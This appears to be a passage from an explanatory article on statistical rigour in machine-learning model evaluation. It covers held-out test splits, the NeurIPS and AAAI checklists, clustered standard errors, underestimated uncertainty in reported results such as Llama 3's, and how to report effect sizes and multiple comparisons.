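The network also recommends that evaluators who adjust prompts or settings do so on separate questions, typically 70–80% of the total, and keep 20–30% for the final result, so that they don't tune a model to the test. This reduces statistical power, because testing on only a quarter of the questions doubles the smallest detectable difference, for example from 3 points to 6. The network adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions in a set matters more. A large benchmark can therefore keep most of its questions for the final test.

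Conference checklists are similarly incomplete. Recent versions of the checklist for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, require authors to state whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance. The instructions also tell them to name the source of variation that the error bars capture, such as the random initialisation or the split into training and test data. This is close to asking for the independent unit, but authors don't have to show that the source fits their claim. Authors who submit to AAAI, another large conference, state how many runs produced each result and whether they used appropriate statistical tests, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Neither checklist mentions correction for the number of comparisons.

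Miller covers paired differences, clustered standard errors and power, but only for two models at a time. Mandujano Reyes extends this to several models, with an omnibus test, corrected comparisons and the estimated variances. He also recommends reporting results both with and without the correct grouping, so that readers can see how much the grouping matters. Reporting both is useful if researchers state clearly which analysis supports their conclusions.

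### How often studies comply

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. It recommends using statistical methods for such comparisons. Zeng and colleagues found a similar omission in more than half of the biomedical papers that compared models.

Studies that do report uncertainty often underestimate it. Miller examined the technical report for Meta's Llama 3 models, a rare example at the time of a developer publishing confidence intervals. The developers ignored the grouping of questions by passage, so their intervals for reading-comprehension tests were probably too narrow. They also applied the formula for right-or-wrong answers to scores with partial credit, which tends to make intervals too wide. Kaplan cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical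 evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The correct values would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as those reported, similar to the ratios Miller found for grouped questions.

Few studies report the smallest effect they could detect. Kaplan reviewed five studies of how the behaviour of deployed models changes over time, and none did so. In a survey published in 2006, Demšar found that authors rarely corrected their pairwise tests for multiple comparisons, but practice may have changed since.

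### Cost, scarce datasets and effect sizes

Researchers most often skip these practices because of the cost of extra runs. For a study that trains its own models, the better design may need fewer runs, as in the example where 28 runs per model could replace 40. Developers will not train a leading language model five times for a significance test, but a comparison of finished models doesn't need several training runs, because its claim is about those particular models and the questions are the independent units. Such a study can support the conclusion that one released model is better than another, but not that one training method is better. Paired differences, clustered standard errors and corrections for multiple tests require no additional runs.

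A shortage of datasets is harder to deal with. If a field has only five suitable datasets, a t-test between two models with the variances of the running example could reliably detect only gaps of nearly 5 points or more. Adding seeds wouldn't help, and neither would splitting each dataset into parts, because the parts share whatever is peculiar to that dataset. Five datasets can't support a broader claim, but the team can report the gap on each and limit its claim to those five.

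Significance tests can distract from the size of an effect, as some critics say, because with enough data even a trivial gap becomes significant. This happened with the two summarisation methods that Hagmann and colleagues compared. A non-significant result may mean that the models are equally good or that the study was too small to detect a difference. When a test finds no change, Kaplan therefore states how large a change could still exist.

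Reporting differences and intervals first, as in the better paragraph above, answers most of this criticism. A team should also decide beforehand how large a gap would matter in practice, since the sample-size calculation uses that number. But replacing p-values with intervals corrects neither pseudo-replication nor multiple testing. An interval from 40 pooled differences is about half as wide as it should be. If the models are equally good and the team highlights the largest of fifteen gaps, an ordinary 95% interval around that gap will exclude zero more than 5% of the time.
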